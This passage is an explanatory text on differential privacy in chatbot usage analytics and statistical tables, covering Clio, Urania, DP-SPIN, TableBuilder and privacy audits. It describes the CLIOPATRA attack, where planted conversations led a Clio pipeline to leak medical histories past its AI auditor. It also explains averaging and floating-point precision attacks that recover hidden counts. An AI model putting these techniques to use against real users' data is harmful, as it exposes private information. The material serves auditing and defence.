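1. What is the privacy unit? If it is one conversation, people who chat a lot get weaker protection.
2. What are epsilon and delta? A release that states neither has no formal guarantee, however careful the company was.
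3. What does the total cover? If the company explored the data to choose its categories, or published a similar table last month, those steps add to the privacy loss too.
4. What noise did the company add, and how much? Readers need its shape and scale to work out a margin of error.
5. Does the company drop small groups by their noisy size or by their true size? A threshold on noisy sizes is post-processing, but one on true sizes can reveal that a single person tipped a group over it.

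### Anthropic Insights

Anthropic studies how people use its chatbot, Claude, with a system that Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced and that the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the accompanying paper, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
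2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. It then groups them by *k-means*, a method that places k centres and assigns each answer to the nearest one.
3. The system drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a description for each remaining group, again without private details.
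5. Another model, the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

This system has no formal privacy unit, epsilon or delta. It adds no noise, and it uses the exact size of each group to decide which ones are too small to publish. Tamkin and colleagues write that differential privacy is difficult to apply to a system that produces rich text, so they combine several imperfect layers of protection. In their audit of 5,000 conversations, no published group contained private data. The audit is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but it does not cover deliberate attacks on the system.

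Exact tallies also let readers recover numbers that the company meant to hide. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The table omits the third category because it is too small, but readers can subtract to find that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person. Adding noise to each tally would prevent readers from recovering the exact number this way.

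Random sampling gives some protection even without noise. Suppose a study uses one conversation in a thousand. A given conversation then has a 99.9% chance of being left out, in which case the published results can't depend on it. This satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a thousand, but so would publishing every sampled conversation word for word. The details Anthropic says it publishes about a study include the number of conversations and the length of the sampling window, but not the total traffic, so a reader can't calculate the actual sampling rate.

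### An outside audit and an outside attack

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the system for the first time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The teams saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it, and the company published the same results in August.

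Before that, Anthropic gave the results to a privacy team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify a user or cause any other privacy harm on Anthropic's written list. The team found no breach. It linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description kept phrases peculiar to that project. This exposed no one, but it shows that distinctive wording can survive every layer of summarising. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to change how it generates descriptions.

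*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a stronger attacker, who adds their own chats to the data to expose someone else's. Kairouz works at Google Research and is also an author of Urania, Google's competing system. The attack ran on a local copy of Clio, not the live service, and its targets were invented medical chats mixed with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. When the system analysed 100,000 chats, the answers were just as reliable but fewer chats were vulnerable. The AI auditor missed major leaks.

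When the researchers reported the overall risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In an appendix, it argues that planting chats is possible but would take far more effort than the reward justifies. The attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the pilot weakens this argument, because outside researchers and their acquaintances can know a study's design. They think the system's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and they cite claims that malicious actors already do this routinely.

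The audit and the attack don't contradict each other, because the Imperial team searched the results of ordinary runs for leaks and could not plant anything. The 65% figure applies to chats already in the data. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, a particular person's chat would rarely be included, though this matters less to an attacker with many possible targets. Raising the minimum group size makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Differential privacy would settle the argument, because its definition already allows for an attacker who wrote every conversation except one.

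### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that resembles Clio but has a formal privacy guarantee. The privacy unit is one conversation.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a program turns the summary into an embedding. Neither leaves the system.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, with parameters ε_c and δ_c. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre and keeps the assignments secret.
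3. The system adds whole-number Laplace noise to the size of each cluster, with parameter ε_size, and skips every cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. It draws some conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each of them from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds Laplace noise with parameter ε_hist, and keeps the most frequent.
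5. A model writes the title and description from those keywords alone.

Basic composition gives the total:

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, with δ = δ_c.

Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the keyword counts use ε_hist of the privacy budget only once, however many clusters there are. Writing the titles is post-processing, because the model that writes them never receives a conversation. An attacker who manipulates that model gains nothing, since it has no private data.

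The proof has a gap at the fourth step. It assumes that every conversation in the cluster contributes to the keyword counts, but the algorithm samples at most a fixed number. If a cluster is slightly larger than that number, removing one conversation lets another take its place. Up to ten keyword counts, instead of five, can then change by 1, and the privacy loss at this step can approach 2·ε_hist. Selecting each conversation independently with the same probability would close the gap, as would doubling the noise.

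The total has a fourth part when the keyword list itself comes from private conversations. In their experiments on a public collection of about a million chats, Liu and colleagues spent an epsilon of 1 on the list and another 1 on the cluster sizes. Adding everything up gives:

| Their name for the setting | Clustering | Keywords | Sizes and list | Total epsilon | Topic overlap with a non-private version |
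|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.08 |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets the odds about one conversation shift by a factor of 148, and it cuts the number of topic clusters from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because the private clustering places many centres where there are few conversations. At these settings, the design protects users more than the value of epsilon does, because a fixed list of general keywords is the only route from a conversation to a title.

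A language model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality. Both sets averaged below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one conversation, someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and the private label was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect one health conversation among 99 others, at a total epsilon of 21. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where guessing would score 0.5. With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

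### A total epsilon of 0.04

Google has since used Urania on its own data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Nano Banana models to make or edit images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and measured 21 yes-or-no features in each, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. They state that the whole paper has a total epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of 0, where the unit of privacy is one conversation.

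That epsilon is far below any in the table above. It lets the odds about one conversation shift by at most 4%. Random sampling explains how such a small number can coexist with useful statistics. The study included each conversation independently with some probability q, a method called *Poisson subsampling*. Let ε₀ be the epsilon of the analysis that runs on the sample. For any set of results S, write P₀ for its probability when a given conversation is not in the sample and P₁ for its probability when it is. Then

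Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1−q)·P₀ + q·P₁

≤ (1−q)·P₀ + q·e^(ε₀)·P₀

= (1 + q·(e^(ε₀) − 1)) · P₀.

If the conversation did not exist, the probability would be exactly P₀. The ratio in the other direction has a smaller limit, so the whole procedure has

ε = ln(1 + q·(e^(ε₀) − 1)).

This is *amplification by sampling*. Turning the formula round gives the epsilon that the analysis itself may use while the total stays at 0.04:

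ε₀ = ln(1 + (e^0.04 − 1)/q).

Tucker-Ray and colleagues do not publish q, so the table shows several possible values. The last column gives the 95% margin of error that noise alone adds to a percentage in a cluster of 2,500 conversations, about the average size. This calculation assumes that the company splits ε₀ equally among 30 statistics and uses Laplace noise.

| Share of conversations sampled | ε₀ | Noise scale per count | Margin in an average cluster |
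|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 750 | ±90 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.34 | 88 | ±11 points |
| 1% | 1.63 | 18 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.1% | 3.73 | 8 | ±1.0 point |

Without sampling, the study's percentages would be meaningless at this epsilon. The true sampling rate is probably below 1%, so ε₀ was probably above 1.63. People had made more than 50 billion images with these models by May 2026, and the sample contains only 5.2 million prompts, though it was larger before the researchers discarded conversations that didn't fit their categories.

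As with VaultGemma's training batches, the smaller epsilon holds only against an observer who doesn't know which conversations are in the sample. Google should therefore never publish the list of sampled conversations or leave it where others could find it.

### How delta became 0

Sampling can't explain a delta of exactly 0, because it multiplies delta by q, which makes it smaller but never 0. The 0 has to come from the analysis itself. The study therefore can't have added truncated or ordinary Gaussian noise to any count, since both need a delta above 0. For the same reason, it can't have drawn its keywords from the private prompts using the partition selection that Urania's paper describes, which is the only step where the original Urania used truncated noise.

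Part of the study is consistent with a delta of 0. To find out which artists people ask the models to imitate, Tucker-Ray and colleagues counted names from a list of the 200 artists with the most Google searches, which does not depend on the conversations. The clustering is harder to reconcile with a delta of 0, because the version in Urania's paper has a delta above 0. Google may have switched to a clustering method with a pure guarantee, taken the centres from public data, or rounded a tiny delta down. The study doesn't specify which. Rounding would make no practical difference to users, but it would make the published guarantee false as stated.

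The fifth question also has no clear answer here, because the researchers excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations "for additional privacy protection" without specifying whether they used noisy or true sizes. If the sizes were noisy, as in Urania's own threshold, the rule is post-processing, so it removes the least reliable clusters but doesn't strengthen the formal guarantee. If the sizes were true, removing one conversation from a cluster of exactly 50 could remove the whole cluster from the results, so delta could not be 0. The tables by country have the same ambiguity, since they list only countries with more than 100 conversations that have the feature.

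Those tables also print more digits than the data support. Estonia ranks third for requests that specify where things go in the picture, with 29.1%, just ahead of Finland with 29.0%. A country that barely passed the cut-off would have about 345 conversations, giving a sampling error of about ±5 percentage points before any privacy noise. Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their results as directional and not necessarily precise, which fits the data better than an exact ranking does.

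They also write that the guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, which is too strong. Differential privacy limits the influence of each conversation, so if 300 colleagues discuss the same person's affair, their conversations together can still affect the published results. The guarantee is also weaker for heavy users. By the group formula, someone who had three image conversations during the 90 days of the study has an epsilon of 0.12, while someone who had 100 has an epsilon of 4, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of 55.

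### Designs that protect the whole user

Liu and colleagues left user-level protection for future work. It is difficult partly because a person with many conversations can move the cluster centres and appear in many clusters, so the company would have to limit that person's contribution at every stage.

Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, avoids this by doing without clusters. It starts from a list of concepts, such as billing errors or late deliveries, taken from public data or from records outside the protected set. A model assigns each protected record to a few concepts, with weights that add up to at most 1. The system then caps each user's total weight at a fixed bound B, so Laplace noise of scale B/ε on every concept protects all of that user's records at once.

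Suppose the chatbot company sets B at 10 and epsilon at 1. The noise on each concept then has scale 10, ten times the scale needed to protect single conversations. Each conversation from a user who had 20 counts half as much as other people's.

Noise on every concept is wasteful when the list is long and the company wants to report only the top few. As an alternative, DP-SPIN can pick the concepts one at a time with the *exponential mechanism*, which chooses at random but strongly favours large totals. A concept with total C has a probability proportional to

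exp( ε′·C / (2B) ),

where ε′ is the epsilon for that pick. The system then adds noise to the chosen totals only, and pays for the picks and the totals separately.

DP-SPIN sets negative noisy totals to 0, and a language model then turns the totals into a written summary. A checking program rejects any draft that mentions a concept outside the table, misstates a number or gets a ranking wrong. It can't catch errors in the table itself, so if noise has put billing errors above late deliveries, the summary will repeat that ranking.

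DP-SPIN can only measure the concepts on its fixed list, while Clio and Urania can discover uses that nobody anticipated. But the list stays the same from month to month, so a company can follow a trend, whereas clusters change with every run. Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and provided user-level protection only for the reviews. Chat logs are likely to be harder, because one person may hold hundreds of conversations on unrelated subjects.

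### When the published share is tiny

Many usage reports include very small percentages, often for the most sensitive behaviour. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. It reports that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%.

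If all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% is 5 conversations, or between 4 and 6 allowing for rounding. If only some were American, the number is smaller. If Anthropic selected political conversations for closer study and then scaled the result, the base could be much larger. A count of 5 would be surprising for Anthropic Insights, which normally suppresses small groups. Annamalai and colleagues mention 50 as an example of the minimum group size. The calculations below use 250,000 as the base.

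Suppose Anthropic wanted to publish the four shares with a total epsilon of 1 and one conversation as the unit. A single conversation could count towards all four, so each count needs Laplace noise of scale 4, which stays within ±12 conversations 95% of the time. The company would then set any negative counts to 0.

| Published share | Conversations | Likely range after noise and clamping |
|---|---|---|
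| 5.75% | 14,375 | 5.745% to 5.755% |
| 0.51% | 1,275 | 0.505% to 0.515% |
| 0.01% | 25 | 0.005% to 0.015% |
| 0.002% | 5 | 0% to 0.007% |

The noise is too small to notice in the first two rows but large compared with the count in the last. About 14% of the time, the published share of rule-breaking requests would be exactly 0%, which a reader could mistake for a finding that nobody broke the rules. Clamping also raises the average of the published counts from 5 to 5.6. That bias is small, but it grows quickly with more noise or a finer breakdown. At a total epsilon of 0.1, the average would be about 23, more than four times the true count. If Anthropic kept epsilon at 1 but broke the shares down by state, the 50 clamped counts of rule-breaking requests would add up to about 103 on average instead of 5.

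Sampling also reduces the noise needed. If the 250,000 conversations were a random 1% of the traffic, the analysis could use an ε₀ of 5.15 and still have a total epsilon of 1. The noise scale would fall to 0.78, and the published figure would usually lie between 0.001% and 0.003%.

At that level the noise is no longer the main source of error. Because the sample is random, a count of 5 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%. Mistakes by the model that labels the conversations can matter even more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000, it would produce five false reports, as many as the whole published count. Anthropic warns in its appendix that Claude tends to err on the side of naming a problem, and advises against reading group sizes as precise measurements of how common a harm is. A publisher who leaves out the noise to keep a tiny share accurate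 therefore gains little, because these other errors remain.

Changes in such a share are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The second figure is about ten times the October one, a rise too large for any plausible noise to create or hide. Anthropic also reports that misuse remained rare. But if the rule-breaking count had doubled from 5 to 10 in a second sample of the same size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

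A larger sample improves the figure more than removing the noise would. With 5 million conversations, a share of 0.002% would be 100 conversations, give or take 20 from sampling. The noise of ±12 would add little to that uncertainty. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run in 2024 at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so 5 million would have cost about $2,400.

A company that can't enlarge the sample can publish an upper bound to avoid reporting a false zero or a falsely precise figure. It could decide in advance to report any share with a noisy count below 25 as "under 0.01%". With noise of scale 4, a share with a true count of 5 would be reported this way 99.7% of the time.

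## Testing whether a stated guarantee holds

A reader of a usage report has to trust that the company added the noise it describes, but outsiders can test the protection when a publisher answers questions on demand. TableBuilder, run by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lets people make their own tables from the census and other surveys. It adds bounded noise to every count but has no privacy budget to limit what the many answers given to one user reveal together.

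### How TableBuilder protects its counts

The Bureau released the census version in August 2009. Marley and Leaver, two of its statisticians, describe a fixed table of noise values from which the system looks up an adjustment for each count. Four rules matter here:

1. **Small, bounded noise.** The system changes each non-zero count by a small whole number, whatever the size of the count. The Bureau does not publish the limit.
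2. **No small counts.** Low counts come out as 0. In its 2016 guide, *Census of Population and Housing*, the Bureau tells users that they will never see a 1 or a 2.
3. **Same people, same noise.** Every record has a secret key. The system combines the keys of everyone in a cell and uses the result to pick the noise. Repeating a question, or describing the same people differently, therefore gives the same answer.
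4. **Separate noise for totals.** The system adds noise to the true total instead of adding up the noisy cells. In *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021), the Bureau advises users to request totals this way because they are more accurate.

Published totals differ from the sums of their cells because the noise is added to each separately, and anyone can measure the difference. Cameron (2023), in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints*, used these differences to infer that the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 2. Until the 2016 census, the Bureau adjusted its tables to add up, which would have hidden the differences.

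### Averaging the noise away

The third rule stops an attacker from averaging repeated answers about one group. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, bypass it by asking about different groups that add up to the same total.

Suppose the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2, each equally likely, and an attacker wants the exact population of a suburb. They divide its residents into ten age bands and split the bands into two parts, say under 40 and over 40. The two noisy counts add up to the population plus two pieces of noise. Another split, such as the odd-numbered bands against the even-numbered ones, has the same true total but different people in each part, so the noise is fresh. Ten bands allow 511 such splits. If the noise runs from −r to r and the attacker averages k splits, the error that remains has variance

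2r(r + 1) / (3k).

With r = 2 and 200 splits, the average has a standard deviation of 0.14, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the exact population 99.96% of the time.

The attack also recovers counts that the system replaced with 0. The attacker finds the exact total for some large age bands, finds the total again with the rare band included, and subtracts the first total from the second. The rare band never appears by itself, so the system never suppresses it.

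An attacker who doesn't know r can find it in a similar way. They query one area for a small table with three counts (men, women and the total), then subtract the total from the sum of the other two. The true counts cancel and leave three pieces of noise, which together can reach 3r in either direction. Of the (2r + 1)³ equally likely combinations, 20 come close enough to either extreme to identify r. When r is 5, that is 1.5% of them, so querying 200 areas gives a 95% chance of finding r.

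For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on synthetic data instead of the real census, using a test interface to the Bureau's algorithm, which added noise of up to ±2. With 400 queries for each value of one attribute, they recovered all 107 counts exactly, including six that the system had suppressed. With 100 queries per value, they recovered 104. In a second experiment on ages from an old US census extract, noise of ±5 gave somewhat more protection, but 500 queries per age still recovered 93% of the counts.

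### How much noise the queries would have needed

The attack needs no knowledge of any individual, while differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows everyone's data but one person's. Such an attacker needs far fewer answers. Suppose ten TableBuilder counts cover ten different groups, and the person in question would belong to all of them. Each count has noise from −2 to 2, so one count rules out one of the two possible datasets with probability 1/5. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

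1 − (4/5)¹⁰ = 0.89.

This is also the *total variation distance* between the two sets of possible answers, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have between them. It equals the smallest possible delta at epsilon 0, and as with any uniform noise, a larger epsilon doesn't lower that delta. An attacker with a 50% chance of guessing correctly before seeing the answer would guess correctly 95% of the time after seeing it.

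Asghar and Kaafar show that the noise limit must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of queries to stop an attacker from averaging the noise away. In the attack on the suburb, each resident belongs to 200 of the 400 groups. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 60 per count to give epsilon 1 and a delta of one in a million across all 400 counts. Noise of ±2 has a standard deviation of 1.4.

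The Bureau acknowledged the vulnerability. It told Asghar and Kaafar that it planned to cap each user's number of queries, allow guests only highly aggregated data and monitor the usage logs. They think tighter access would help but doubt the query cap and the monitoring, because nobody knows how many queries are safe with fixed noise, and an attacker can hide the revealing queries among harmless ones. They also recommend publishing the noise limit, since attackers can find it anyway and honest analysts need it.

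### The Bureau's noise as differential privacy

Bailie and Chien, two of the Bureau's methodologists, had calculated the privacy guarantee for one TableBuilder answer. Their paper, *ABS Perturbation Methodology Through the Lens of Differential Privacy*, puts epsilon at 1.253 and delta at 0.53 for counts below 7, and epsilon at 0.693 and delta at 0.04 for larger counts. They stress that a delta of 0.53 doesn't mean a 53% chance that someone is identified, because an attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards and link the cell to a real person.

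That is fair for one answer, but the total grows quickly over many answers. Their delta is the probability of a distinguishing event. At 0.04 per count, an attacker who knows everyone else's data has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such event across 100 different tables that include the person. Bailie and Chien conclude that with unlimited queries the method satisfies the definition only if delta is at least 1, which is no guarantee, so in their words, "Practically, this means it is not DP."

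*On the Connection Between the ABS Perturbation Methodology and Differential Privacy* (Sadeghi and Chien, 2024) shows how to choose better noise for one count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) picks the most unpredictable distribution with a mean of 0, a given variance and a hard limit. When the limit D is the same in both directions, this is whole-number Gaussian noise cut off at ±D. As with any truncated noise, delta can't fall below the probability of the most extreme value, so raising the variance without moving the limit can increase delta. With a limit of ±11, the lowest delta possible at any epsilon is about 0.05 in a million for a variance of 4 and about 300 in a million for a variance of 10.

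The proposed recipe chooses the variance from epsilon and D together. At epsilon 1 and a limit of ±15, it gives a delta of about 45 in a million. Truncated Laplace noise gives a delta of one in a million at the same epsilon with a limit of ±13.7, so Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single count with a hard limit. The analysis also assumes that every count is at least D, which leaves out the small counts that most need protection.

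The Bureau has not announced such a change to TableBuilder. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment TableBuilder* (2022) describes registration, logging and the power to remove users who break the rules, but does not mention a cap on queries. Its *2026 Census product guide* (2026) lists planned previews, graphs and ready-made tables for the new census data, due from June 2027, and mentions no change to the noise. In *Methodological News, June Quarter 2025* (2025), the Bureau reports that it has explored differential privacy for its cross-sectional data and is now looking at time series.

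### Auditing a program by experiment

Someone who can run the publisher's program can test its guarantee directly. An *empirical audit* has three steps:

1. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and a set S of results that should be more likely under D.
2. They run the program many times on each dataset and count how often the result falls in S. The share under D is the true positive rate (TPR), because an attacker who guesses "D" whenever the result is in S would be right that often. The share under D′ is the false positive rate (FPR).
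3. They compare the two rates with the limit that differential privacy sets, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Solving for epsilon gives a lower bound on the real one:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

The measured rates vary by chance, so the auditor uses the low end of a confidence interval for TPR and the high end for FPR. If the resulting lower bound on epsilon exceeds the publisher's claimed epsilon, the claim is false. The auditor can also fix epsilon and calculate a lower bound on delta, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* describes. An audit that finds no violation doesn't prove the claim, because another pair of datasets or another set S might have exposed one.

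The choice of datasets matters a great deal when testing bounded noise. Suppose a company claims epsilon 1 for the debt count, and an auditor runs the company's program 100,000 times on each of two datasets. The table compares one correct program with three faulty ones. The last column uses one-sided 95% limits for each rate.

| Program | True counts | Result to look for | Share of runs | Lower bound on epsilon |
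|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise of scale 1, clamped at 0 (correct) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 50% and 18% | 0.98 |
| Noise halved because the result is clamped anyway | 0 and 1 | 0 | 50% and 6.8% | 1.98 |
| Negative results redrawn at scale 1 | 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 0.1 | 9.5% and 2.4% | 1.34 |
| Results clamped to the largest exact count | 412 and 411 | Exactly 412 | 50% and never | 9.7 |

Many results can fall at the end of the range even when the program is correct. Its two shares of zeros differ by a factor of e, which the guarantee allows. Halving the noise raises that factor to e².

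Redrawing negative results without correcting the noise scale produces a ratio above e in a narrow band next to the boundary, but no pile and no impossible value. An auditor who compared only counts of 411 and 412 would miss the violation, because those counts almost never need a redraw.

The real epsilon in the last row is infinite, but no finite number of runs can show that. *UniAud (2025)* notes that the largest epsilon an audit can demonstrate depends on the number of observations, even if every guess is correct. With 100,000 runs per dataset, that maximum is about 10.4.

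### Why tiny deltas are hard to test

If an event never occurs in n runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because an event with probability p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand runs without an impossible result therefore show only that such results occur less than about three times in a thousand. To support a delta of one in a million, the auditor needs about three million runs without an impossible result.

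Proving that delta is too large can take even more runs. If the company adds truncated Laplace noise and rounds its limit down from 13.7 to 13, delta nearly doubles, to 1.9 in a million. Three million runs would produce about six results that could not have come from the neighbouring dataset, which is still compatible with a rate just under one in a million. Ten million runs would produce about 19, which is usually enough to prove the violation.

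A computer can draw ten million noisy counts in seconds, but a whole pipeline that clusters conversations or trains a model is far slower to run, and a failed audit doesn't reveal which part of it is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* avoids both problems by checking the program's internal steps. The auditor runs the program on D and records every noisy result, then runs it on D′ but makes each noise step return the result recorded in the first run. Anything the program computes from noisy results alone must then be identical in both runs, so any difference is a leak. The auditor also checks the declared sensitivity of each noise step.

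This check detects a data-dependent range without statistical testing. If the program clamps to the largest exact count, the upper end is 412 in one run and 411 in the other, so a single comparison exposes the mistake. The method found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, even though the auditors stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested. It relies on the noise steps being correct. For custom noise steps, the auditors run each one many times on its own and add up the estimated losses with a privacy accountant.

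### Auditing in a single run

For large models, even a hundred training runs are too expensive. A *one-run audit* trains the model once with many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. The auditor then guesses which canaries the model was trained on. Under a pure guarantee, Thomas Steinke and colleagues proved in 2023, the number of correct guesses can't tend to be higher than if each guess were independently right with probability

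e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% at epsilon 1. If the auditor gets significantly more than 73% right, the real epsilon is above 1.

An auditor can test the guarantee for a table of counts by making a dataset with 1,000 invented topics and flipping a coin for each to decide whether it has one user or none. They run the program once, adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count. They guess "one user" for every noisy count of 1 or more and "none" for every count of 0 or less, and make no guess for the counts in between. On average they make 684 guesses, of which 500 are right. That gives a lower bound of about 0.86 on epsilon, not far below the true value of 1.

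The statistics are harder when delta is above 0. One model learns from all the canaries at once, so the guesses are not independent, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. *PrivacyGuard (2025)*, a set of auditing tools, includes a method that accounts for this. In a test with made-up scores, the best setting reached an empirical epsilon of 5.356 with 249 correct guesses. Auditors who try many settings and report only the best can overstate the bound, so they should choose the setting beforehand or correct for the search.

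An earlier one-run method gave bounds that were too low for Gaussian noise, so it could miss real violations. If an audit gave a bound of 1 for a program whose true epsilon is 4, the program would look more private than it is. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report bounds that match the true guarantee for approximate differential privacy, and say that all previous one-run methods fell short of this.

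### Gaps in computer noise

An audit can also miss very small numerical errors. The proof for Laplace noise assumes that the noise can take any real value, but a computer can represent only some of those values. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this can destroy the guarantee.

Most programs make Laplace noise by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm, multiplying by the scale and choosing a random sign. If U could only be 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, the noise at scale 1 could only be 0, ±0.13, ±0.29, ±0.47, ±0.69, ±0.98, ±1.39 or ±2.08. If the program then published 411.69, the true count would have to be 411, because any other whole number would need noise that isn't on this list. For example, 412 would need −0.31. The program would therefore reveal the exact count even though it hadn't drawn an extreme value.

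Real computers can generate many more values of U. Java's standard method, for example, can generate 2⁵³. But the possible results are also much more finely spaced, and the gaps still differ between neighbouring datasets. All four general-purpose privacy libraries that Mironov examined were vulnerable. Clamping to a range doesn't help, because a result such as 411.69 is already inside it.

Counting results over repeated runs is a poor way to find these gaps because the same long decimal rarely comes up twice. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, instead calculate the exact probability of every result a program can produce. They used 16-bit numbers, for which U has only 2,048 possible values, and compared true values of 0 and 1. For each of three ways of computing the logarithm, they found a result that was possible under one true value and impossible under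 the other. An exhaustive search took 20 to 40 seconds. They expect the same problems at higher precision, where checking every case would take far longer.

### The snapping mechanism

Mironov's remedy is to round the noisy result to a grid that is the same for every dataset. His *snapping mechanism* has four steps:

1. Clamp the true value to a range from −B to B, fixed in advance.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale λ, drawing U so that every number the computer can represent between 0 and 1 is possible, and using a logarithm that is accurate to the last digit.
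3. Round the result to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ.
4. Clamp it to the same range again.

Rounding removes the low-order digits that could reveal the true value, since thousands of slightly different values could produce a published figure of 412. Clamping the true value can't increase the sensitivity, because it never moves two values further apart. It also limits the computer's rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers. The last clamp is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

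Small errors remain, so the mechanism's epsilon is slightly higher than the intended one. With ordinary 64-bit numbers and a sensitivity of 1, it is

ε + 2⁻⁴⁹ · B · ε.

For epsilon 1 and a range of ±1 million, the extra part is about two billionths. It is larger in the 16-bit version that Susag and Hsu tested. With an intended epsilon of 1 and a range of ±10, they proved a guarantee of epsilon 1.06 for true values of 0 and 1.

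Snapping reduces precision somewhat. At epsilon 1 the grid consists of whole numbers, so the debt count loses almost no precision. At epsilon 0.1 the noise has scale 10 and the grid has steps of 16, so the company could publish 400 or 416 but nothing in between. The rounding raises the standard deviation of the error from 14.1 to about 15.

### What libraries do now

Many tools instead add whole-number noise, which suits counts because any true count can produce any whole number. Google's libraries draw from discrete distributions and round to a fixed grid, according to *Precision-based attacks and interval refining (2022)*. IBM's library leaves the result unrounded and combines random draws so that an attacker would need far more computation to reverse the noise. The paper also describes new attacks on existing libraries and proposes a general fix that simulates drawing an exact decimal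 and then rounding it.

Gaussian noise has the same weakness. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time (2025)* cites 2022 attacks on it and recommends discrete noise for both distributions. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy (2021)* notes that snapping and discrete sampling need much more complex code than the textbook method. That complexity gives a company good reason to use a maintained library instead of writing its own.

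The time it takes to generate whole-number noise can still leak information about the noise's value. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy (2026)* cites timing attacks on discrete Gaussian noise. Like the leak from counting redraws, these attacks matter mainly for a live service such as TableBuilder.
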